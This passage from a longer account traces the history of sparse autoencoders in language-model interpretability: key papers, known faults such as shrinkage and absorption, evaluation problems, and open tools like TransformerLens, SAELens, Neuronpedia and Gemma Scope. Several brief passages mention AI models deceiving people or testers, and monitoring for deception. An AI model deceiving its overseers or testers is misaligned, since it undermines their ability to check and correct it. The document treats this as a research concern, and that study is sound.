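The results on a real language model, with 31 million parameters, were much less clear. SAEs of different sizes learned largely different directions. In the artificial data, a dictionary that was too large contained dead latents, which never activate. On the language model, even a dictionary of more than 100,000 latents had none. The team offered this as very weak evidence that the model had over 100,000 features. One of the researchers later regretted publishing the number, because many readers had made too much of it, and suspected that the SAEs had needed more training. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* describes a second attempt on a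 tiny model whose layer had 64 neurons. This time the results looked much more like those from the artificial data, and the researchers estimated that about 600 features were easy to label, including one that responded to the full stop after "Mr".

Other people began using the method before any large company had published on it. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment on artificial data with public code. It also mentions two other replications, by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* taught the idea with small numerical puzzles. Between late April and late September 2023, at least nine forum posts that linked to the interim report had titles about the method, though a few people could have written most of them.

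The same author who regretted the number also estimated, in a retrospective comment, that the report led to between 0.1 and 4 months of progress that would not otherwise have happened. Such estimates are rare, and the small figure is plausible because an Anthropic researcher had replied to the original post that the company was already working on very similar things. The report probably affected who worked on SAEs and how soon, but someone would have tried them anyway.

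The first full paper came from a group that included people with no post at a company or university. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) listed EleutherAI, a research collective that develops open models, as an affiliation for three of its five authors. Hoagy Cunningham also listed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Aidan Ewart also listed the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Robert Huben listed no affiliation. Sharkey, the fifth author, had moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Charitable funders supported two of the others, and a cloud company provided computing time. By April 2024, Cunningham was co-writing Anthropic's research notes.

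They trained SAEs mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small models whose parameters anyone can download. They used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

To judge interpretability on a large scale, Cunningham and colleagues adapted an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 generated a description of what a latent responded to, based on the five text fragments that activated it most. GPT-3.5 used only this description to predict the latent's activation on other fragments, half of them highly activating and half random. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. Scores for the first five latents in one dictionary, which the team didn't select for quality, ranged from −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object"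 to 0.57 for a latent that responded mainly to the number 5. On average, latents scored well above single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

The team also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should answer "Bob". They ran the model again with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied latent activations from the second run into the first until the first run's output resembled the second's. This took fewer changes with latents than with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

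But the SAEs lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. They also found no obvious best setting for sparsity, which they took as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to divide up the activations. The paper later appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

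### Anthropic's one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October 2023. Anthropic had first tried to build models without superposition, but this didn't make the neurons readable. Bricken and colleagues explained why using an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition.

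They then trained SAEs on a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis covers a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of other languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent in the first.

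The team had chosen such examples because they were easy to check, so they also assessed a broader sample. Adam Jermyn, the former astrophysicist who had contributed to the toy model, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude also predicted the activations of latents better than those of neurons. When it used descriptions to predict which output tokens each one promoted, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

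This is much better evidence than a collection of striking examples, although all the human scores came from one annotator, who was also an author. The main limitation was that the model had only one layer and was far weaker than any commercial system. Even in this model, the 4,096 latents recovered only 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%, but it had 256 latents for every neuron.

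### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, though the SAEs were trained only on text. Others responded to insecure code, flattery or deception. Templeton and colleagues warned that finding a latent for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone.

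Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one they were studying, to rate how closely text samples matched the proposed meaning of a latent at different levels of activation. They also held latents at artificially high values and watched what the model wrote. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude, for a day. People could understand the demonstration without knowing any mathematics, so it could interest those who would never have read the paper. It shows that the latent can control behaviour, but not that researchers understood how the model works.

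The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. About 65% of that SAE's latents were dead.

Two weeks later, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% of them dead, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They relied less on individual examples and more on measurements that others could repeat. They checked how much the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions, whether the dictionary contained latents for properties that researchers expected to find, whether simple text patterns could predict when latents were active, and whether each latent affected only a few outputs. Most of these scores improved with larger dictionaries. Still,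 replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction made it only about as good as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Known faults and proposed repairs

These papers gave other researchers a method that worked well enough to be interesting and had faults they could describe precisely. One fault, called shrinkage, comes from the L1 penalty, which is meant to limit how many latents are active but also makes the active ones too small. As a reader pointed out under Conjecture's report, if a single latent should have the value 2 and λ is 1, the SAE minimises (2 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5.

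Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two fixes in 2024. Their Gated SAE uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how strongly, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. Their JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent during training, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Gao and colleagues used a simpler rule, TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

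Suppose three latents whose directions are at right angles should have the values 2, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the L1 penalty lowers each value by 0.5, but not below zero, leaving 1.5, 0 and 0. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 leaves 2, 0 and 0, and so does a TopK SAE with k = 1.

TopK has its own drawback, because it activates as many latents for a simple input as for a complicated one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that BatchTopK addresses this by sharing one budget of active latents among a batch of inputs.

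A latent is dead if its ReLU outputs zero for every input, and it stays dead because training then receives no signal about how to change it. When Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on MLP layers with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active often enough to be scored. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly, which left 168 of 4,096 dead. By April 2024, Anthropic had revised the loss and the starting weights and reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead without resetting, though the team still listed shrinkage as a problem. Gao and colleagues added a second loss term that trained dead latents to rebuild what the active ones had missed.

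Feature splitting is less obviously a fault. As a dictionary grows, one latent tends to divide into several more specific ones. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. Anthropic presented dictionary size as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model. This is convenient, but it fits poorly with the idea that a model has one definite list of features to recover. If the list depends on dictionary size, researchers can't tell when it is complete.

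Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues found latents that seemed to respond to words beginning with a particular letter but failed on certain words for no apparent reason. A latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short", because another latent specific to "short" already carried the first-letter information.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "short" requires two directions at right angles, one for the letter and one for the word, each with strength 1. Two separate latents have a combined penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. As a result, anyone who uses the letter latent as a detector will miss some words. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that, because of splitting and absorption,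 an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent. This is a serious weakness for alignment researchers who hope to monitor a model for deception.

Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs (2025) to prevent absorption. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, one inside another. The first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. The early latents can't rely on later, specialised ones to fill gaps, so they tend to stay general.

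### Who did the follow-up work, and on what

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a "flurry of followup work" and cite eleven examples, all from 2024, which show how many different tasks the method created for researchers. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues trained larger SAEs. Tom Lieberum and colleagues, and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, released trained SAEs that others could use. Two of the examples are the Gated and JumpReLU papers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues and Aleksandar Makelov worked on ways to evaluate SAEs. Dan Braun and colleagues changed the objective so that the SAE preserves the model's output and not just its activations. Connor Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs to attention layers, and Liv Gorton applied them to InceptionV1, the model with which the field had begun.

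Braun had already worked on the subject, co-writing the Conjecture report ten months before Anthropic's paper, and his co-authors in 2024 included Sharkey. Still, the eleven works show that SAEs became a shared subject within a year.

Other projects used SAEs to study older questions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Anthropic's April 2024 notes summarise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained SAEs throughout a 70-million-parameter model and traced how latents in one layer influenced those in later ones. This returned to the original aim of explaining circuits, with latents in place of neurons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a series of short experiments that hadn't met its standard for a full paper. In one, the team tried to steer GPT-2 XL with single latents. A latent for anger worked better than an existing steering method, but a similar attempt with weddings had mixed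 results. Anthropic's notes also described unfinished ideas that others could pursue. For example, its researchers suggested that while they were busy, someone else might like to investigate training SAEs so that each latent affects only a few of the model's outputs.

Sparse coding was not new to language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work on it by NLP researchers from 2018 onwards, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that Zeyu Yun and others applied dictionary learning to a transformer's residual stream in 2021, more than a year before the toy model of superposition. That earlier work did not prompt a comparable wave of research, which suggests that the technique alone was not enough. The toy model later gave researchers a reason to expect more features than dimensions, and so to look for them with large dictionaries. But interest in language models also grew over the same period,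 and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Whether better scores meant better understanding

A newcomer needs some way to tell whether an idea has worked, but Bricken and colleagues looked for a single reliable measure of an SAE's quality and found nothing satisfactory. They first tried measuring the total information in the dictionary and its codes, but the results often didn't match their own sense of which latents were interpretable. They then combined manual inspection, reconstruction error, how often latents were active, and tests on toy models where the right answer was known.

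Most later papers compared SAEs on two easily computed numbers, the average number of active latents and how much of the model's loss the reconstruction recovers. A new variant counted as an improvement if it recovered more loss with the same number of active latents. Anyone with a graphics processor and an open-weight model could try to beat an existing result and write it up. Anthropic's own researchers worked this way too, writing in April 2024 that they were generally excited by changes that consistently lowered the SAE's loss by at least 1%, though they acknowledged that this loss was not what they ultimately cared about.

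Some evidence suggests that the scores measured something real. In a preliminary experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic doubled latents or set them to zero in a four-layer transformer and compared the damage with that from other changes to the activations. Changing the latents affected the model more than he would have expected by chance. In the one-layer model, latents scored far higher than neurons in both the automated scoring and Jermyn's blind scoring. But a score that reflects such a large difference may still not distinguish a good SAE from a slightly better one.

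A small change in settings can make an SAE miss most of the features it is meant to find. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test with 128 invented features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20 but only 23.4% with k set to 50. On a real model, researchers can't see whether the SAE has found most of the true features or missed them. A larger k also usually lowers the reconstruction error, so they can't detect the problem from that error alone.

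The broadest comparison was *SAEBench* (2025), in which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of several designs and tested them on eight measures, including automated interpretability, absorption, and how well researchers could use the latents to remove unwanted knowledge from a model. Improvements in sparsity and reconstruction, the usual measures, did not reliably lead to better results on the more practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures, so researchers who relied only on those would have rejected them. But they did much better on tests of whether latents separated concepts cleanly, and their advantage grew with dictionary size.

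This finding weakens the claim that the variants steadily improved understanding. They could still have drawn researchers in, because a clear target can attract contributors even if it turns out to be the wrong one. SAEBench also gave researchers new targets by scoring absorption and concept separation, which new designs could improve.

A more basic problem appeared when researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard quality scores, including automated interpretability, were broadly similar for random and trained models across several sizes and layers. This seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who had shuffled the weights of their one-layer model as a check. They found many latents that responded to a single word and others they couldn't interpret.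 They concluded that training produces richer structure.

The two results are compatible if the automated scores miss the difference that the human readers noticed. A latent that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe and predict, so it can score well even though it reveals almost nothing about what the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from the later study only that, in several of the tested settings, the average scores could not separate learned computation from structure that exists without training. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that an SAE has revealed how a model works, but the finding doesn't show that every latent in a trained model is an artefact either.

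Changing a latent and watching the output gives stronger evidence. But if researchers replace the original activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE failed to capture, and that alone may change the model's behavior. They usually avoid this by keeping the original activation x and adding only the intended change, D(f′ − f), where f′ is the edited code.

Even a clean edit can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case, constructed by Makelov and others, in which a single direction combines a part that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. An edit along this direction carries the signal from the first part to the second and changes the model's answer. This makes it look as though the researchers have found where the model stores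 the concept, even though the model never uses that connection in normal operation.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model doesn't use a latent when it does. A model may compute the same thing in two places, so removing one latent changes nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore distinguish between recovering the right features, describing them accurately, identifying the computation the model performs, and doing something useful. Researchers later disputed whether SAEs were more useful than simpler methods such as linear probes. Golden Gate Claude is an example of useful control, even if the explanation of how the latent works turns out to be wrong.

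## Open tools and training routes for newcomers

Newcomers could work on the faults in published methods only if they could run those methods. In mid-2022, someone outside the large AI companies could download a language model but had to build most of the tools for studying its internals, including a way to read and change activations while the model ran. Anthropic's researchers had internal software for this. Once SAEs became popular, newcomers needed trained SAEs as well, which for larger models cost far more than a student could spend. They also had to find a question small enough to finish and someone experienced to check the answer. Between 2022 and 2025, a small number of people, some of them new to the field themselves, removed many of these obstacles.

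### Reading and changing activations

A language model normally returns only its predictions for the next token. To see the intermediate calculations, a programmer attaches hooks, which are short functions that run when the model reaches a chosen step and can save or overwrite the numbers computed there. Developers arrange and name the parts of their models differently, so hooks written for one model often fail on another.

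Neel Nanda ran into this problem when he tried independent research after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He went on to write TransformerLens, a free software library, and recalls in its documentation that he got "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good software for using and training models, but very little for working out what they compute. Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built a tool for this inside Anthropic, called Garcon, and Nanda modelled the core of TransformerLens on its interface.

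TransformerLens lets a user load a model, run it on a text and get back its predictions and internal activations in two lines of code. Other functions edit, remove or replace activations during the run, so the user can test whether a component has the effect it seems to have. The introductory example loads GPT-2 without a graphics card. By June 2026, the library worked with more than 9,000 open models.

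The public TransformerLens repository dates from 26 August 2022, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Anthropic published its paper on the toy model of superposition a few weeks later, so the paper's reception can't explain why Nanda built the library. By May 2024, the repository had 954 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 216 forks, which are copies that other programmers make to modify. These figures measure attention better than use, since people often bookmark software they never run.

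The TransformerLens documentation lists eight research works that used the library, five of them with Nanda as an author. They include the study of Othello boards, a method for finding circuits automatically, and an analysis of how a four-layer transformer completes Python documentation. None has sparse autoencoders in its title, so in its early years the library mostly helped people enter interpretability through other topics.

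Connor Kissane and Joseph Bloom, both users, are two further examples. Kissane partly reproduced Anthropic's results on induction heads, and Bloom examined a decision transformer, a transformer that chooses actions instead of words. Kissane later led work applying SAEs to attention layers, and Bloom became one of the main developers of SAE software. SAEs seem to have redirected both after they had started in interpretability.

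### Using SAEs that someone else has trained

Bloom had been a data scientist at a software start-up that served academic laboratories and drug companies. He maintained TransformerLens for a time, and in early 2024 Nanda mentored him in the MATS training programme. He trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and released them. Together they contain about 300,000 latents.

He and David Chanin, who had led the study of absorption, maintain a library called SAELens. It lets users train SAEs, load released ones and analyse their latents, according to SAELens' *SAE Lens*. TransformerLens once included its own SAE functions, but in version 2.0 its maintainers moved them to SAELens. To load an SAE, a user gives the release name and the position in the model. The SAELens documentation also links to tutorials, including one on training an SAE from scratch, in Google Colab, a service that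 runs code on Google's computers through a web browser.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, doesn't require programming. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI. He first made it a game with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). In early 2024, with Bloom's guidance, Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site for SAE research. SAEs therefore changed what he worked on but did not bring him into interpretability, which he had entered before Anthropic published its first SAE results in October 2023.

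Each latent on Neuronpedia has its own page showing the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. The layout follows pages that Anthropic published for its own SAEs and that Callum McDougall reproduced as open software. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the latent activates. Lin and Bloom considered this essential because the texts that activate a latent most can give a misleading impression of what it does. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, they demonstrated the feature with a latent in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small that seemed to respond to Star Wars. They entered a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the latent activated on both names. Neuronpedia also supplies written explanations, which GPT-3.5 generated for the first SAEs. Lin and Bloom acknowledged in the announcement that these were "not currently amazing".

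When Lin released the site's code in March 2025, its database held more than 60 million latents and similar objects from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. By October 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) listed 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately. The SAEs come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University, and from individuals such as Chanin and Andy Arditi. The site's funders include Anthropic and charities concerned with AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Ecosyste.ms' *neuronpedia* recorded 794 stars and 98 forks for the code in April 2026, but these counts probably miss people who only use the website.

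### What a full set of SAEs costs

Cunningham and colleagues could train an SAE on a very small model in less than an hour. The resources needed rise quickly with model size, partly because activations take up much more space than the text that produces them. Each token produces thousands of numbers at every point in the network a researcher wants to study.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually detailed figures for the storage used in training SAEs. The team at Google DeepMind trained SAEs on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models, and released the SAEs on 31 July 2024. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single position in the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes, roughly the capacity of a hundred one-terabyte laptops. The disks must also deliver more than a gibibyte per second, or the processors sit idle.

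The processing time follows from the other figures. An SAE with 131,000 latents needs 45 milliseconds for one batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Eight billion activations make about 1.95 million batches, so one training run takes

1.95 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds,

or about 24 hours. A university laboratory might afford that once. But the right sparsity isn't known in advance, so researchers usually train several SAEs at each position and compare them.

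Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three positions in every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, and at selected layers of the largest. They wanted to let other researchers trace circuits, which requires following latents from one layer to the next. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different sparsity. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the project's computing power at about 15% of that used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

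Google DeepMind released the SAEs for Gemma 2 under a permissive licence, with a tutorial, a demonstration on Neuronpedia and a list of open problems that the SAEs might help solve. It said it did so because the cost of training SAEs was limiting research outside industry. It also hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability, which would give Google free outside research on its own models.

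In January 2025 the interpretability start-up Goodfire also released SAEs for two of Meta's models, the larger with 70 billion parameters (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Google then released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which has SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Because transcoders describe what a layer does to activations, rather than the activations at one point, they make it easier to trace how one latent affects a later one. Some versions in the release span several layers, and these are harder to train because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. The download page for one of the sets, Google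 DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, links to notebooks that run in a browser. Researchers soon used the release in their own work. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it to study how further training changes a model.

The SAE results influenced these releases more than they influenced TransformerLens. Recent excitement about SAEs prompted Lieberum and colleagues' release, and McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs. Without the results, Google would have had no reason to spend so much on training SAEs. If the releases helped people enter the field, the original papers deserve some of the credit, even for newcomers who never read them.

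### Running models too large for one machine

Released SAEs don't help much if a researcher can't run the model they were trained on. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Loading them requires at least eleven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing text requires additional memory.

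Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, proposed that researchers share one copy of a model. Their team, mostly at Northeastern University, wrote NNsight, a library that lets researchers write the code for an experiment on an ordinary computer. NNsight turns the code into a graph that specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. If the researcher adds one setting, NNsight sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that already has the model in memory. NDIF runs these steps as part of the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. Several people can use the same copy at once.

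The paper's example uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researcher gives the model the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10, which changes the output from "truth" to "lie". Setting the neurons takes three lines of NNsight code, compared with six in the standard software.

The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern $9 million for NDIF. In its announcement, NSF said this kind of access to the largest models was unavailable in academia at the time. On its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF now claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. It doesn't explain there how it counted them, and a citation doesn't always mean that the author used the service.

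### One project in 2022 and again with released SAEs

Suppose a student who can program but is new to interpretability wants to know whether GPT-2 Small has a feature for Star Wars and uses it to predict names such as Skywalker. The model has 124 million parameters, so a laptop can run it. The times that follow are rough estimates.

In autumn 2022, the student spends the first week either learning TransformerLens, which is a few months old at most, or writing her own hooks. She then needs to find the right direction. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072), and a paper she has just read gives her reason to doubt that any of them responds only to Star Wars.

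A newcomer's practical option is a linear probe. To detect Star Wars, for example, she collects several hundred passages about it and several hundred about other things, then trains a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two sets apart. The training takes minutes, but choosing the passages takes a week or two. If the Star Wars passages mention spaceships more often than the others, the probe may learn to detect spaceships instead, so she has to add other science fiction to the comparison, check the results and try again.

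At the end she has one direction, for the concept she chose beforehand. To search for directions without choosing concepts first, she would need an SAE, and Conjecture won't publish its interim report until December. She could write one herself from the older literature on sparse coding. Storing one layer's activations for 100 million tokens would take about 300 gigabytes, and she would then have to work out what thousands of unlabelled latents meant. A careful probe project might take six weeks, while the SAE version could take several months and might not work.

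Two years later, another student with the same question opens Neuronpedia and searches for "Star Wars". The results include the layer 9 latent that Lin and Bloom had demonstrated. She types in sentences about Darth Vader, then about Star Trek, astronomy and ordinary wars, and notes where the latent activates. By the end of the afternoon she has a reasonable idea of what it responds to, though she can't yet explain a few strange examples.

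The next day she opens a free Colab notebook and loads the model and the SAE for layer 9. The SAE gives the latent's activation f for each token, and the latent's direction d is the same for every token. To remove the latent, she subtracts f × d from the residual stream and leaves everything else unchanged. She then measures how much the probability of the correct name falls.

Suppose the probability falls from 70% to 30% when she removes the Star Wars latent. To interpret that drop, she removes other latents that are just as active on the same words. If removing those lowers the probability to about 35%, any disturbance of that size damages the prediction, and the Star Wars latent isn't special. If the probability stays near 70%, she has good evidence that the Star Wars latent matters. She should still train the first student's probe as a baseline, because it may find a better direction,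 and check whether absorption makes the latent miss some names.

The checks take about a week, and writing up the result as a forum post, with links so readers can examine every latent, takes about another week. The whole project takes two or three weeks and costs nothing. Most of the time saved is in finding a direction worth testing. The tests take nearly as long as before, so a student in a hurry can save the most time by skipping them.

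A newcomer who wants to repeat the project on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters can load an SAE from Gemma Scope. The model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so they may have to rent a larger graphics card for a few hours. Training the SAE themselves would take a day on eight specialised chips and as much storage as a hundred laptops have.

### Finding a question and someone to ask

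Newcomers need problems to work on as well as good software. Nanda compiled a list of them, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He also wrote a guide to getting started, a reading list and a long explanation of the field's terms, and recorded videos of himself doing research. The TransformerLens documentation links to all of these and encourages newcomers to try one of the problems. According to the documentation, when no one has done something yet, the reason is usually that there aren't enough people, and the field is young, with a lot of "low-hanging fruit" and a low bar for entry.

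The list had a section on superposition, which led at least one team to enter a competition. In 2023, Apart Research, which runs short research events called hackathons, held its third on interpretability. Four participants tried to cover as much of the superposition section as they could, and *Experiments in Superposition* (Thaman, Rigg and colleagues, 2023) describes four small projects that resulted. Nanda and two others are also listed on the report.

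One team studied whether attention heads can share work the way neurons do. They trained a one-layer transformer with 32 very small attention heads and no MLP layers to add six-digit numbers, and it reached about 98% accuracy. They then switched off every head but one and looked at how that head affected the answer for each pair of digits. Different combinations of heads helped with different sums, which fits the idea of shared work but doesn't rule out simpler explanations.

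In another project, Thaman and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to Anthropic's toy model and found that it seemed to suppress superposition when features were rare. They also trained networks with 20 to 120 hidden neurons on 32 features. Every network had polysemantic neurons, even those with far more neurons than features. This is another case where polysemanticity doesn't require superposition. Only the output layer had a ReLU, so nothing pushed the feature directions to line up with individual hidden neurons.

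A third project, a website for browsing the neurons of a small story-writing model, was unfinished when the hackathon ended. The fourth team found some structure in the weights of a model of this kind. The structure disappeared when they replaced the weights with random numbers, but they didn't work out what it meant. They concluded that they had "made pretty pictures" and hoped that staring at models had improved their intuition.

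The report is direct evidence that a problem list led four people to choose superposition. It is much weaker evidence about why they entered the field, because it doesn't explain what brought them to an interpretability hackathon or what they would have worked on without the list. The same is true of students who met the toy model as coursework. Three students on a machine learning course at the University of Cambridge reproduced several of its main results for a poster, including the geometric shapes and the diagrams of phase changes. They had already enrolled in machine learning, so the paper gave them a project but probably didn't draw them into the field.

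ARENA, a training course in the engineering side of alignment research, offers a more structured start. Its interpretability tutorials, written by Callum McDougall, use TransformerLens and include exercises, solutions and code to copy. Learners build GPT-2 from scratch, study induction heads, and then reproduce a well-known circuit analysis of how GPT-2 Small predicts which person in a sentence receives something. By the end, they have used most of the standard techniques on a case where the answer is known. McDougall later led the Gemma Scope 2 paper at Google.

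MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs participants with experienced researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key point of entry, since 2021, for people who come to interpretability from outside machine learning. It therefore began before the toy model appeared, and it also covers other parts of alignment. Some participants were important to the development of SAEs, including Hoagy Cunningham, who was soon co-writing Anthropic's research notes. Bloom was a participant when he and Lin announced the new Neuronpedia, and in the announcement they recommended ARENA or MATS to people who wanted to learn to work on SAEs.

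By then the routes had started to support one another. Nanda built the library that ARENA teaches, wrote the problem list behind the hackathon project, mentored Bloom at MATS and co-wrote both Gemma Scope papers. This makes it hard to separate the influence of the SAE results from his influence as a very active teacher. He might have brought many of the same people into interpretability by offering different problems, though they probably would not have worked on SAEs.

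Careers such as Cunningham's and Bloom's show that these routes could lead from a first project to a research job, but not how often they did.

### Whether easy tools led to easy questions

Some people who welcomed the tools also worried about the kind of work they encouraged. In an afternoon, a newcomer can use a browser to find a latent, name it and publish a screenshot. If the tools make this kind of project much easier than any other, the field may produce many descriptions of latents in small models without making progress on the difficult problems.

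Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found a pattern that fits this concern. They took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research and checked how the models studied scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, where random guessing gives 25%, even though much more capable open-weight models had become available. But the sample includes experienced researchers as well as newcomers, and the team blamed the expense and engineering difficulty of large models. If they are right, tools that reduce these obstacles would help.

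Gaps in what newcomers read may have done more harm than shortcuts in the software they used. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides to the field often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out earlier work by NLP researchers. Someone who learns from such a guide can spend months on a problem that others have already studied, which a longer reading list would easily prevent. NLP researchers noticed the repetition, and in 2023 Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

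Nanda responds to the concern about small models by arguing that many important problems don't need large ones. He has a point, because a model's size is a poor measure of how hard a question is. Researchers discovered induction heads in two-layer transformers, and they could check an SAE's latents against the true features only in toy models. Small models are less useful for studying abilities that only large models have, including several that alignment researchers care about, such as the ability to deceive testers.

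The people who built the tools also used them to look for faults. Chanin, who maintains SAELens, discovered absorption. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published the SAEBench results, which had cast doubt on the usual measures, on Neuronpedia. In their announcement, Lin and Bloom asked "what if SAEs suck?" and answered that they hoped their work would help people find out as soon as possible.

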